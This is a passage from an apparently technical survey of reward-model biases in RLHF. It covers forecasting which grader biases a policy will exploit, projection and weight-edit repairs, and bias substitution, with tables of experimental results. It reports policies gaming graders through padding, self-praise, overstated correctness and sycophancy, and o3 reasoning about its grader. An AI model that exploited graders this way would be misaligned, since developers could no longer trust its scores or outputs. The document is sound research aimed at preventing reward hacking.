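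Because only the base model differed, this experiment gives stronger evidence of where the bias came from than a correlation between finished reward models could. It doesn't locate the bias in the activations or show how it persists through preference training. A bias map of one grader may not describe another, even if both learned from the same preferences, so a developer who changes the base model needs to measure the biases again.

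## Whether a bias map can forecast exploits

A bias map gives the effect of each mapped feature on a grader's score. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so a feature's effect can change the policy only if some of the policy's answers to a prompt contain the feature and others don't. The feature with the largest effect may therefore not be the one the policy exploits first. A forecast also needs a sample of the policy's answers, to measure how often each feature appears, how much it varies and what tends to appear with it.

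### From score effects to a forecast

Under the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty, the average level of a feature *f* in answers to a prompt becomes

new average of *f* = E[*f* × exp(*r*/β)] ÷ E[exp(*r*/β)],

where *r* is an answer's reward and E is the average over the starting policy's answers. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so let *r* be the distance from the prompt's average reward. Under light optimization, rewards differ by much less than β, and exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. The denominator is then close to 1 and the numerator close to E[*f*] + E[*f* × *r*]/β, which leaves

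change in the average of *f* ≈ Cov(*f*, *r*) ÷ β.

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to earn more reward. A bias map supplies one part of it, the number of points *b* that the feature adds to the score. If the feature varies independently of everything else that affects the score, the covariance is *b* times the feature's variance. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that contain it.

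Suppose β is 2 and a map lists three features:

| Feature | Effect on score | Share of answers | Variance | Predicted rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | +1.0 | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.5 points |
| Headings | +0.6 | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.6 points |
| Extra caveats | +0.3 | 30% | 0.21 | 3.2 points |

The bias map ranks invented references first, headings second and caveats last, but caveats spread more than five times as fast as either of the other two. The policy almost never invents a reference and almost always uses headings, so training has little variation in either feature to select from.

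Features rarely vary independently, and the covariance also includes the effect of whatever accompanies them, such as length or quality.

The rule describes only the policy's initial change. If β were 0.1, the optimal policy, calculated with the exact formula, would include invented references in more than 99% of answers and caveats in about 90%. A map's ranking may therefore predict which exploits eventually dominate better than it predicts which comes first, provided the policy keeps producing them. That would fit the runs by Lyu and colleagues in which the first exploit gave way to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

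Their results also suggest how much a map alone would miss. The false-positive rate, which depends only on the grader, identified the first exploit in 6 of 12 runs, while exposure identified it in all 12. The covariance rule explains why. For a pattern that the judge either accepts or rejects, the covariance is

propensity × (false-positive rate − share of all answers accepted),

and dividing this by the standard deviation of the rewards gives their expected-advantage score exactly. But these patterns were fixed strings, and nobody had mapped the judges' activations, so the comparison is only a stand-in for a test of a bias map.

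### Forecasts recorded before 54 training runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They made a bias map from text instead of activations by deleting a feature from a response, leaving every other character in place, and measuring how the score changed.

The experiment started with six policies, built on Qwen3-1.7B, that had already trained against a reward model. Copies of that reward model were then retrained to raise or lower how much each copy valued four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. Pairing each policy with each of the eight altered reward models and one control gave 54 runs of 200 steps.

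Before the runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with every reward model and recorded two forecasts. One used the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. The other combined the change in the effect of each feature listed in the map with how those features varied together in the policy's responses. Because this second forecast also used the policy's responses, a map on its own would probably have done worse.

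The table shows how much of the observed change each forecast explained. It leaves out two reward models under which many responses reached the length limit.

| Feature | Covariance with the change in reward | Map of listed features |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The map did well on the features it contained but failed on length, whose effect no one can measure by deletion. A reward model that gave more credit for headers also tended to give higher scores to the longer responses that contained them, and only the covariance captured this. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added the measured effect of ordinary sentences to the map, its share rose from 50% to 73%, so a fuller map would close much of the gap.

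The scaling coefficients, one per feature, were fitted after these runs, so the table tests the pattern of changes and not their absolute size. The coefficients were 41 to 49, far below the 200 that 1/β would give, because the policies had not reached the optimum. A stricter test kept the coefficients fixed and replaced the reward model with three others, two trained on more data and one built on Llama. In that test, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change at step 200. When GRPO replaced the simpler algorithm used in the main runs, the covariance forecast explained 75% and the bias map 55%.

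Wang, Zhang and colleagues also predicted damage, measured as the gap between the original reward model's score and a gold score from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the altered reward models almost matched the observed one (a rank correlation of 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the observed ranking had largely reversed (−0.77), although the feature forecasts still held. The ranking of the three replacement reward models did not reverse.

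These results raise a problem for bias maps, because the better forecast didn't need one. A developer who has the grader and some of the policy's answers can directly compute the covariance between any measurable feature and the score. A map could still help with rare features. If a feature appears in one answer in a thousand, a sample contains too few cases to estimate the covariance well, but a map made from edited answers can supply the feature's effect on the score. A map could also help separate deserved reward from undeserved reward, which the covariance can't do. Length may have a high covariance with the score because longer answers contain more information, and a test that changes only length can show how much of the reward is bias.

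### The same rule in a large training campaign

A version of the rule has also been useful at a much larger scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a model with 501 billion parameters. For a behaviour that appears in a share *p* of answers, the AI company Reflection uses

change in log-odds per step ≈ 2 × *k* × *g* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *g* is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of other answers, in standard deviations within a group, and *k* is a learning constant fitted to one completed run. The product *g* × *p*(1 − *p*) is the covariance again, this time in the units that GRPO uses. Reflection measures *p* and *g* from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning starts.

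A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method based on the best of several sampled answers. Reflection reports that the equation also predicted whether a reward function would amplify or suppress misbehaviour, but gives no overall accuracy for these predictions. The company used the forecasts to change rewards and add filters against rigid templates and needless markdown. This is good evidence that developers can act on such forecasts, although it comes from scores and behaviour rates, not a map of the grader's activations.

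### A suggestive match with self-praise

One feature in the map by Xu and colleagues, the claim of careful revision, does resemble a known exploit in which policies trained against rubric judges learned to praise themselves. The claim raised Llama's scores by 0.41 points on school mathematics and by up to 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also reports that models in controlled environments learned to overstate the correctness of their answers.

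This match doesn't test forecasting, because the judges in the map didn't train those policies, nobody recorded a prediction, and self-praise was already a known exploit. A forecast would also have needed the policies' starting rates. It could easily have been wrong about timing, since self-praise was the slowest of the exploited biases to appear in CHERRL even though every bias earned the same bonus.

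### Objections to forecasting from a map

Xu and colleagues fitted their directions mostly to cues that lower scores. These directions may still help forecast exploits, because under GRPO a policy also gains by avoiding penalties. This doesn't apply to cues that a policy never writes, such as a note that other reviewers disliked the answer. A map meant for forecasting should therefore start from features that vary in the policy's own answers.

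Biases can also interact, so adding up their separate effects can give the wrong total. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text from about 18,500 responses, the reward model's score fell by 0.174 standard deviations. Deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both kinds of formatting lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum. Either kind was apparently enough to get most of the reward for formatting, so testing them one at a time made both look less important than they were. A developer can measure the most common combinations as well as single features. The direct covariance already includes interactions between biases in the answers the policy currently writes.

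A map can become outdated as the policy's answers change. In the same study, the altered labels changed the effect of list markers in the retrained reward models by an average of 0.88 standard deviations on answers from before reinforcement learning, but by only 0.32 on answers from the partly trained policies. For headers and bold text, the change fell only from 0.73 to 0.64, so that part of the map transferred much better. The best remedy is to measure again during training. In another experiment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues lowered the value of formatting and recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. It had doubled with a β of 0.02 and changed sign with a β of 0.005, which no forecast from the starting policy would have shown.

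Unknown features are a harder problem. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing reward models correct only biases that someone has specified in advance. Maps made from edited answers have the same limitation, but automated searches can find more features to include. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model preferred one answer to another, without a preset list of features. They tested each reason by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Depending on the reward model and the size of the explainer, 38% to 48% of the proposed reasons changed both scores in the expected direction. The rest failed at least one test, so a developer needs to check each proposal before adding it to the map.

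Some influences may have no feature that a reader could name. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass from a judge to a policy through the judge's scores alone, even in runs where the answers were numbers and the policy moved very little from its starting distribution (a KL divergence of 0.089). An audit that works by editing the text would then have no feature to change. The judge's activations might still represent the trait, which would give an activation map an advantage over a text audit, but this is untested.

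Højmark and colleagues found o3 reasoning about its grader. A policy that does this could reach an exploit that the starting samples didn't contain, but training reinforces an attempted exploit only if the grader rewards it. A bias map can therefore help predict which attempts training will reinforce, even if it can't predict which ones the policy will make. A developer could also prompt the policy to propose exploits and have the grader score them before training.

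### Forecasts from preference data or the policy's activations

Forecasting exploits from the preference data used to train the reward model would warn developers even earlier, but the retraining experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues shows only that the data can indicate the direction of a bias. For each feature, they added about 600 pairs, each consisting of a response and a copy without the feature, and shifted the training labels to favour one or the other. For headers and list markers, the reward model's bias moved in the intended direction in all 16 cases. But the size of the change depended heavily on which answers they measured it on, and they based their forecasts on the measured scores, not the label shifts.

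The starting policy's activations are another possible signal. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to track 15 features inside Qwen3.5-2B while it trained on school mathematics for 20 steps. Before training, they chose the five features most positively correlated with reward, the five most negatively correlated and five with almost no correlation. The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, mostly within five steps, while the uncorrelated ones stayed near their starting levels.

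The covariance rule predicts this direction, although the feature here is internal rather than visible. But choosing the strongest correlations made the test easier. The reward was also for correct answers, with no grader bias to exploit. Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that each feature kept the same meaning. In an ordinary run, training could change the features.

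Activation features can also look more informative than they are. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) found features in Llama-3.1-8B that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning, but most of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. A simple classifier that counted words reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83 on the same task, and three cues (length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer) reached 0.70. Showing that activations improve a forecast therefore requires showing that they add something beyond what the text alone can predict.

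### An experiment to test the idea directly

No study seems to have used a map of a grader's activations to predict which exploit a policy would learn first, and then trained the policy to test the prediction. Existing work uses such maps mainly to explain or repair graders. *SteerRM* (2026) finds features related to formatting in reward models and suppresses them. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) selects features by comparing cases of reward hacking with normal answers, so its map depends on hacking that has already happened.

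A direct test could begin with six open-weight graders from different model families, three for developing the method and three held out. At least one could be the kind of reward model described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), whose scores trace back to a small number of readable features. Researchers would map 10 to 15 features that the policy already produces at different rates, such as headings, caveats, references and claims of careful revision. They would then sample the starting policy's answers and record a ranking of likely first exploits from each of these methods:

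| Method | Data from the grader | Data from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map alone | Effect of steering along each bias direction | None |
| Activation map with variation | The same | How the features vary together |
| Text audit with variation | Change in score when someone edits the feature | How the features vary together |
| Direct covariance | Scores of the policy's own answers | Level of each feature in those answers |
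| Exposure | Rate of undeserved credit for each feature | Propensity |

Exposure needs to be measured somewhat differently here, because headings and caveats appear in both good and bad answers. One option is to count how often adding one of these features makes a judge accept an answer that a reference grader rejects.

The most informative test compares the activation map with the text audit when both use the same data from the policy. If the activation map predicts exploits better, the advantage must come from the grader's activations. The policy data could explain the improvement if the map only beats the false-positive rate or propensity alone.

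The methods will often agree, and runs where they agree can't show which is better. The researchers should therefore choose combinations of grader and policy where the methods' rankings conflict, as Lyu and colleagues did when they planted pairs of patterns. They should also define onset and set the number of runs in advance. A rise in useful caveats isn't an exploit, so they would use a reference grader that supplies no reward to check whether each feature spread without improving quality. Control runs with a grader retrained to ignore the top-ranked feature would show whether the predicted bias caused that feature to spread.

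The mapmakers would then apply the same procedure to the three held-out graders without further adjustment. To test for unknown features, a separate team could give one of these graders a bias that the mapmakers don't know about. The mapmakers would have to find that bias by searching the grader's activations before policy training begins. Otherwise, the map would count only as a list of biases they already knew about.

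Such an experiment would require only modest compute. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU-hours for all their work, and the 54 main runs by Wang, Zhang and colleagues took about 770. Both groups used policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so researchers would still need to repeat a positive result on a larger policy.

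## Removing known biases from the grader

A developer who has found a bias in a grader can try to remove it before training begins. If the grader is a reward model with open weights, the developer can remove the direction that represents the bias from the model's activations each time it scores an answer, which doesn't require retraining the model.

### Removing a direction by projection

Let *h* be the activations for an answer and *v* a bias direction, scaled to length 1. The repair replaces *h* with

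*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

The dot product *h* · *v* (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how far the activations extend along *v*. Subtracting that much of *v* from the activations removes their component in that direction, so that component can no longer affect the score.

Suppose there are two activations, the score is the first plus half the second, and the padding direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A plain answer has activations (5, 5), so *h* · *v* is 7 and *h*′ is (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The table compares this answer with a padded copy and with a better answer.

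| Answer | Activations | Score | Activations after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (5, 5) | 7.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Padded copy | (6.2, 6.6) | 9.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Better answer | (6, 5) | 8.5 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0.9 |

Before the projection, the padded copy scores higher than the better answer. After it, the padded copy ties with the plain answer and scores below the better one. But the better answer's lead over the plain one also shrinks, from 1 point to 0.4, because the improvement in quality had moved the activations partly along *v*. Projection works best when improvements in quality don't move the activations along *v*.

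### Biases that yield and biases that resist

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this repair on five reward models. They calculated each direction as the difference between the average activations for contrasting sets of answers, measured just before the model computes its score.

The length experiment used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the repair.

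| Reward model | Correct answer, unpadded | Correct answer, padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa, the oldest model, favoured padding. The repair lowered its accuracy on padded answers to about chance, which suggests that it had been responding to length rather than correctness. The other four penalized padding, probably because their developers had overcorrected for length bias during training. The repair closed about three quarters of the gap in three of these models, but only about a quarter in Skywork's Llama model.

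Removing a penalty for length on one dataset can strengthen a preference for length on another. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the same repair cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues then built new directions from answers to open-ended prompts and tested them on 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts from the same benchmark. The correlation among answers to the same prompt moved towards zero in all five models. That correlation is more relevant to GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer should build the direction from prompts like those in the training run.

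A weaker correlation with length doesn't guarantee better choices, however. When each model picked the best of the 64 answers, the repaired versions of four models had length-adjusted win rates of 51% to 54% against their originals, but the repaired AllenAI model won only 46%.

The repair almost eliminated the bias against hedging. Before it, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. But part of the preference for directness was justified, since a direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. On mathematics questions that Skywork's Llama model got right, it preferred the direct version every time before the repair and 60% of the time afterward.

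Removing only part of a bias direction can work better than removing all of it. Fein and colleagues added a stated confidence of low, medium or high to answers, then measured the correlation between the level each model preferred and whether that model had got the question right. Removing all of the component raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model. For the AllenAI model, removing half of the component raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.10.

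Projection reduced order bias in some models. A model with this bias favours options in a multiple-choice question by their position, so a policy could exploit it by choosing the favoured position when unsure. On mathematics questions, projection reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for the AllenAI model, but had no effect on Skywork's Llama model.

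Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. On one benchmark, projection reduced this from 36.5% to 16.0% for Skywork's Qwen3-8B model. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped the model on questions it had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, projection made the AllenAI model worse in both respects. The activations seem to represent agreement with a user in much the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing the direction also discards useful information.

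The fifth bias is toward the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one pairing. All five reward models, including those built on Llama, gave higher scores to text that was relatively predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, so the bias isn't just a preference for the reward model's own family. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant too, but the evidence is weaker because they don't report the effect of projecting it out.

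Removing several directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest fall was 1.9 points, in the AllenAI model. However, the formal test counted any loss below five points as acceptable, and five points is about the gap between the benchmark's first- and fifth-ranked models.

### Editing the weights that produce the score

A developer can get the same result by changing the reward model's final weights. If the score is *w* · *h* plus a constant, projecting *v* out of *h* is equivalent to replacing *w* with *w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*. In the two-number example, the weights change from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3), which gives the same scores as the projection.

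*BiasReducer* uses an adjustable version of this edit:

*w*′ = *w* − λ × (*w* · *C*) ÷ (*C* · *C*) × *C*,

where *C* is the direction in which activations vary together with an attribute, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 the edit is a full projection, and above 1 it turns a bonus into a penalty. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, the method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

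It then chooses which edits to apply to each new set of answers, without needing to know which answers people prefer. It ranks the attributes by how strongly they covary with the score and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four. For the same reward model, sycophancy ranked first on one benchmark and length on another.

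The covariance is close to the quantity that predicts which features will spread early in training, so this ranking should favour fixing the biases a policy is most likely to exploit. The two quantities differ because *BiasReducer* pools answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

A direction that detects a bias well may still work poorly for removing it. The method finds attributes with a kind of sparse autoencoder, which has its own direction for each attribute. When those directions replaced *C*, the single-edit version's average gains on three benchmarks fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point each.

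### Edits inside the network

Other methods edit earlier layers of the network or individual neurons. *SteerRM* starts with 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one in markdown and one in plain text. It uses a published sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to the markdown, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining features. Most formatting features appeared in the first few layers.

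RM-Bench, the benchmark used to test the repair, helps separate its benefit from the damage it does. In the Hard part the wrong answer has the better formatting, in the Easy part the correct answer does, and in the Normal part both have the same. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. Some of the fall on Easy is expected, since formatting had been helping the models there. The 1.0-point fall on Normal is a better estimate of the damage.

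*SteerRM* also tried subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain answers from the activations at several layers, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. This subtraction removed the same amount from every answer, including plain ones. Projection removes only as much of a direction as each answer contains, so the result doesn't count against it.

An edit made for one reward model can damage another. Removing the features found in a Skywork model from the reward model Tulu raised Tulu's accuracy on Hard from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its accuracy on Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. Removing features chosen for Tulu itself had barely changed its accuracy on Normal.

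In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons in a reward model whose activations correlate most strongly with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They then fix those neurons at their median values, so that they no longer respond to the answer. They fixed 1.7% of neurons in one reward model, GRM, and 0.085% in another, FsfairX. The benefit was small. A simple length penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard much more, but it reduced accuracy on Easy.

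*Causal Reward Adjustment* adjusts the scores of process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. In one example, such a model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. People label steps as hacked or normal, and a sparse autoencoder then identifies features that distinguish the two groups. The method scores each step as if those features were present and as if they were absent, and averages the two scores, usually with equal weight. A step that would score 0.97 with the features and 0.35 without them gets 0.66 either way, so including them doesn't raise its score.

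| Method | Input | Edit | Effect on bias | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Contrasting answers | Remove directions from the final activations | Average penalty for hedging falls from 22.6 points to about zero | −0.8 points on RewardBench 2 |
| *SteerRM* | 500 markdown and plain-text pairs | Set ten features to zero | +7.3 points on RM-Bench Hard | −1.0 on Normal, −5.1 on Easy |
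| Shinoda and colleagues | 500 benchmark examples | Fix selected neurons at their medians | +1.9 (GRM) and −0.8 (FsfairX) on RM-Bench Hard | +0.2 and +0.1 on RewardBench |
| *Causal Reward Adjustment* | Steps labelled by hand | Average the score with and without suspect features | Less reward hacking in searches for mathematics solutions | Final answers more often correct |
| *BiasReducer*, up to four edits | About 67,000 preference pairs, plus rewritten answers | Change the final weights | +8.3 on RM-Bench Hard, +18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, +6.9 on JudgeBiasBench | Loss capped at 2 points on held-out pairs |

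The methods used different reward models, so the table can't rank them. Some bias benchmarks also reward overcorrection. Arena-StyleConflict contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a grader that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. For one reward model, *BiasReducer* set λ to 1.5 for length on this benchmark, which is past neutral. A benchmark that also included pairs where the longer answer is better would reveal the overcorrection.

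### Policies trained with repaired graders

Better benchmark scores don't show that training against a repaired grader produces a better policy. Neither Fein and colleagues nor *SteerRM* trained a policy, and *Causal Reward Adjustment* uses its scores only to choose between solutions from an unchanged policy.

Shinoda and colleagues trained policies, but with DPO. Their reward models picked the best and worst of five existing answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B learned from those pairs. Both policies had higher length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo with each of the two repaired reward models, by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

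Less bias probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. Repairing GRM lowered the share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, from 54.9% to 51.7%. With FsfairX the share stayed at about 63%, yet policies trained on its labels still improved by 1.7 and 2.4 points. DPO is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns from a fixed set of answers can't keep searching for new ones that exploit the repaired grader.

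*BiasReducer* tests this more directly. It trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, using either the original or the edited version of a reward model built on Mistral-7B. The prompts, KL penalty and training schedule were the same for both reward models. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5, which supplied no reward, assessed each policy's answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Grader used in training | Quality, 1–10 | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
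|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original grader made Qwen much wordier and barely improved the quality of its answers. The edited grader prevented most of the increase in wordiness and improved quality more. Llama's quality improved equally with both graders, but with the edited one its answers became less verbose than before training.

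With 100 prompts, the differences in verbosity between the two graders are a little more than twice their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain both. The differences in sycophancy are only four and eight answers. The comparison also involves only one reward model and no repeated runs, and results can vary a lot between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 also checked for unsupported confidence, but the results for the trained policies don't include it, so they don't show whether the policies came to exploit that instead.

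Eighty rounds may also be too few for slower exploits, such as self-praise in CHERRL, to appear. The result is good evidence that an edit can reduce a known bias's effect on a policy early in training, but it doesn't show that the reduction would last through a long run.

### When to retrain instead

The main alternative is to retrain the grader on examples that contradict its bias. *RewardExplainer* searches for the reasons behind a reward model's preferences, and each successful test of a reason produces edited answers that a developer could turn into training pairs. Someone must first decide which reasons are biases, because some, such as a clearer explanation, are good reasons to prefer an answer.

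*BiasReducer* compared its edits with retraining on pairs built from the original preference data and with retraining on answers rewritten to change particular attributes. The table shows average accuracy across five reward models.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained, preference data | Retrained, rewritten answers | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
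| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Editing had a higher average than retraining on preference data on all three benchmarks, but retraining did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. Editing also had an advantage because the method could choose its edits after seeing each benchmark's answers, though not which answers people preferred.

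Editing is the better first choice when a bias has a clear direction, as length and hedging often do. It takes little compute, needs little data once the direction is known, and is easy to weaken or undo if accuracy falls. It also suits a developer who expects to adjust the edit as the policy's answers change.

Retraining makes more sense when the bias overlaps with something the grader needs. For sycophancy, the training pairs should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, so that the grader learns to tell them apart instead of ignoring the user. Retraining also suits failures that simple edits to an answer can't capture, such as accepting empty responses. Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated that failure by retraining.

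Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses, as it did in the verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. Developers who retrain a grader should therefore repeat the whole audit, including tests with empty and nonsensical answers, rather than check only for the bias they meant to remove.

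## How optimization moves to another bias

A repair can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. The policy keeps gaining from every other feature the grader overrates, and removing one source of undeserved reward can push it further towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution* and studied when it occurs. The methods they retested include the projection repair for reward models, which Lamparth and Fein had both worked on.

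### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. To discourage long answers, they changed the reward to

reward = (reward model's score) − λ × (tokens in the answer) ÷ 100.

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. With λ at 8, cutting 50 tokens from an answer is worth 4 points.

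| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC here is the chance that the policy states more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

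Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage, though how it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimization moved from length to confidence, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But a length penalty would cut hedges even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. It could also cut useful reasoning before the answer, which might explain why accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. Repeating the runs with a reward model that doesn't favour confidence would help separate these explanations.

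The penalty may also have been too strong. Lamparth and colleagues chose its size by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model overrated length. Fein and colleagues had earlier found that a Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B already penalized padding on mathematics problems, so there may have been little length bias to remove.

### How a bias can return after a repair

Many repairs estimate how much a score depends on a feature and subtract that amount. To analyse them together, Lamparth and colleagues define a grader's linear reliance as

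*g* = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ*r*],

where Φ is the list of measured features, *r* is the grader's score and E is the average over a set of answers. These are the coefficients from a linear regression of the score on the features. If the coefficient for length is 0.5, one extra unit of length goes with half a point more, among answers whose other listed features are equal. The repair for feature 1 is then

repaired score = *r* − *g*₁φ₁,

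where φ₁ is the level of that feature in the answer. Running the regression again on the same answers gives zero for feature 1 and the same coefficients as before for the others. The repair is therefore certain to pass this check.

The audit distribution is the set of answers used for the check. Training depends on the policy-induced distribution, the answers the policy writes once it has been optimized against the grader. Reliance can be zero on the audit distribution but nonzero on the policy-induced one.

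For example, let a grader's score be

2 × length + 2 × confidence,

with both features in standard units, and let the audit measure only length. In the audit answers, longer responses hedge more, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. The measured reliance on length is 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1, because lower confidence offsets half of the bonus for length. Subtracting 1 × length leaves a score of

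length + 2 × confidence,

and the measured reliance falls to 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. If the policy then learns to sound confident at any length, the correlation disappears and the reliance becomes 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. The length bias has returned without any change to the grader.

Measuring confidence as well would solve this example, but only because the score is exactly linear in the two features. If, for example, extra length earned points up to 300 words and lost points after that, a regression on short audit answers would give the wrong correction for long ones.

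### One audit, four outcomes

Even if the reliance on length stays at zero, the repair can change other features. By the covariance rule for light optimization, subtracting *g*₁φ₁ from the reward changes the outcome for any other feature φⱼ by

−*g*₁ × Cov(φ₁, φⱼ) ÷ β,

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. If *g*₁ is 0.5, β is 1 and length has a covariance of −0.4 with confidence, the repair raises average confidence by 0.2. The same formula applies to accuracy. It is exact when the reward is linear and the features follow a normal distribution, the setting that Lamparth and colleagues use for their main proof.

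The same repair of a bias towards length can thus have four different results, depending on the starting policy:

| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Effect on confidence | Effect on accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, equally confident | None | Rises | Successful removal |
| Less accurate, less confident | Rises | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| More accurate, less confident | Rises | Falls | Substitution |
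| More accurate, equally confident | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

The GRPO experiment's outcome matched the third row. Lamparth and colleagues also count a repair as substitution if another bias changes and true quality stays the same.

Their impossibility theorem shows that no score computed only from audit answers can always tell the four outcomes apart. They construct four starting policies that produce the four outcomes with the same grader, repair and audit answers, so every audit score is the same in all four cases. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates between audit answers, correlations with length and any combination of them. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer wouldn't help, because the difference lies in what the policies write. Standard reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench have this limitation.

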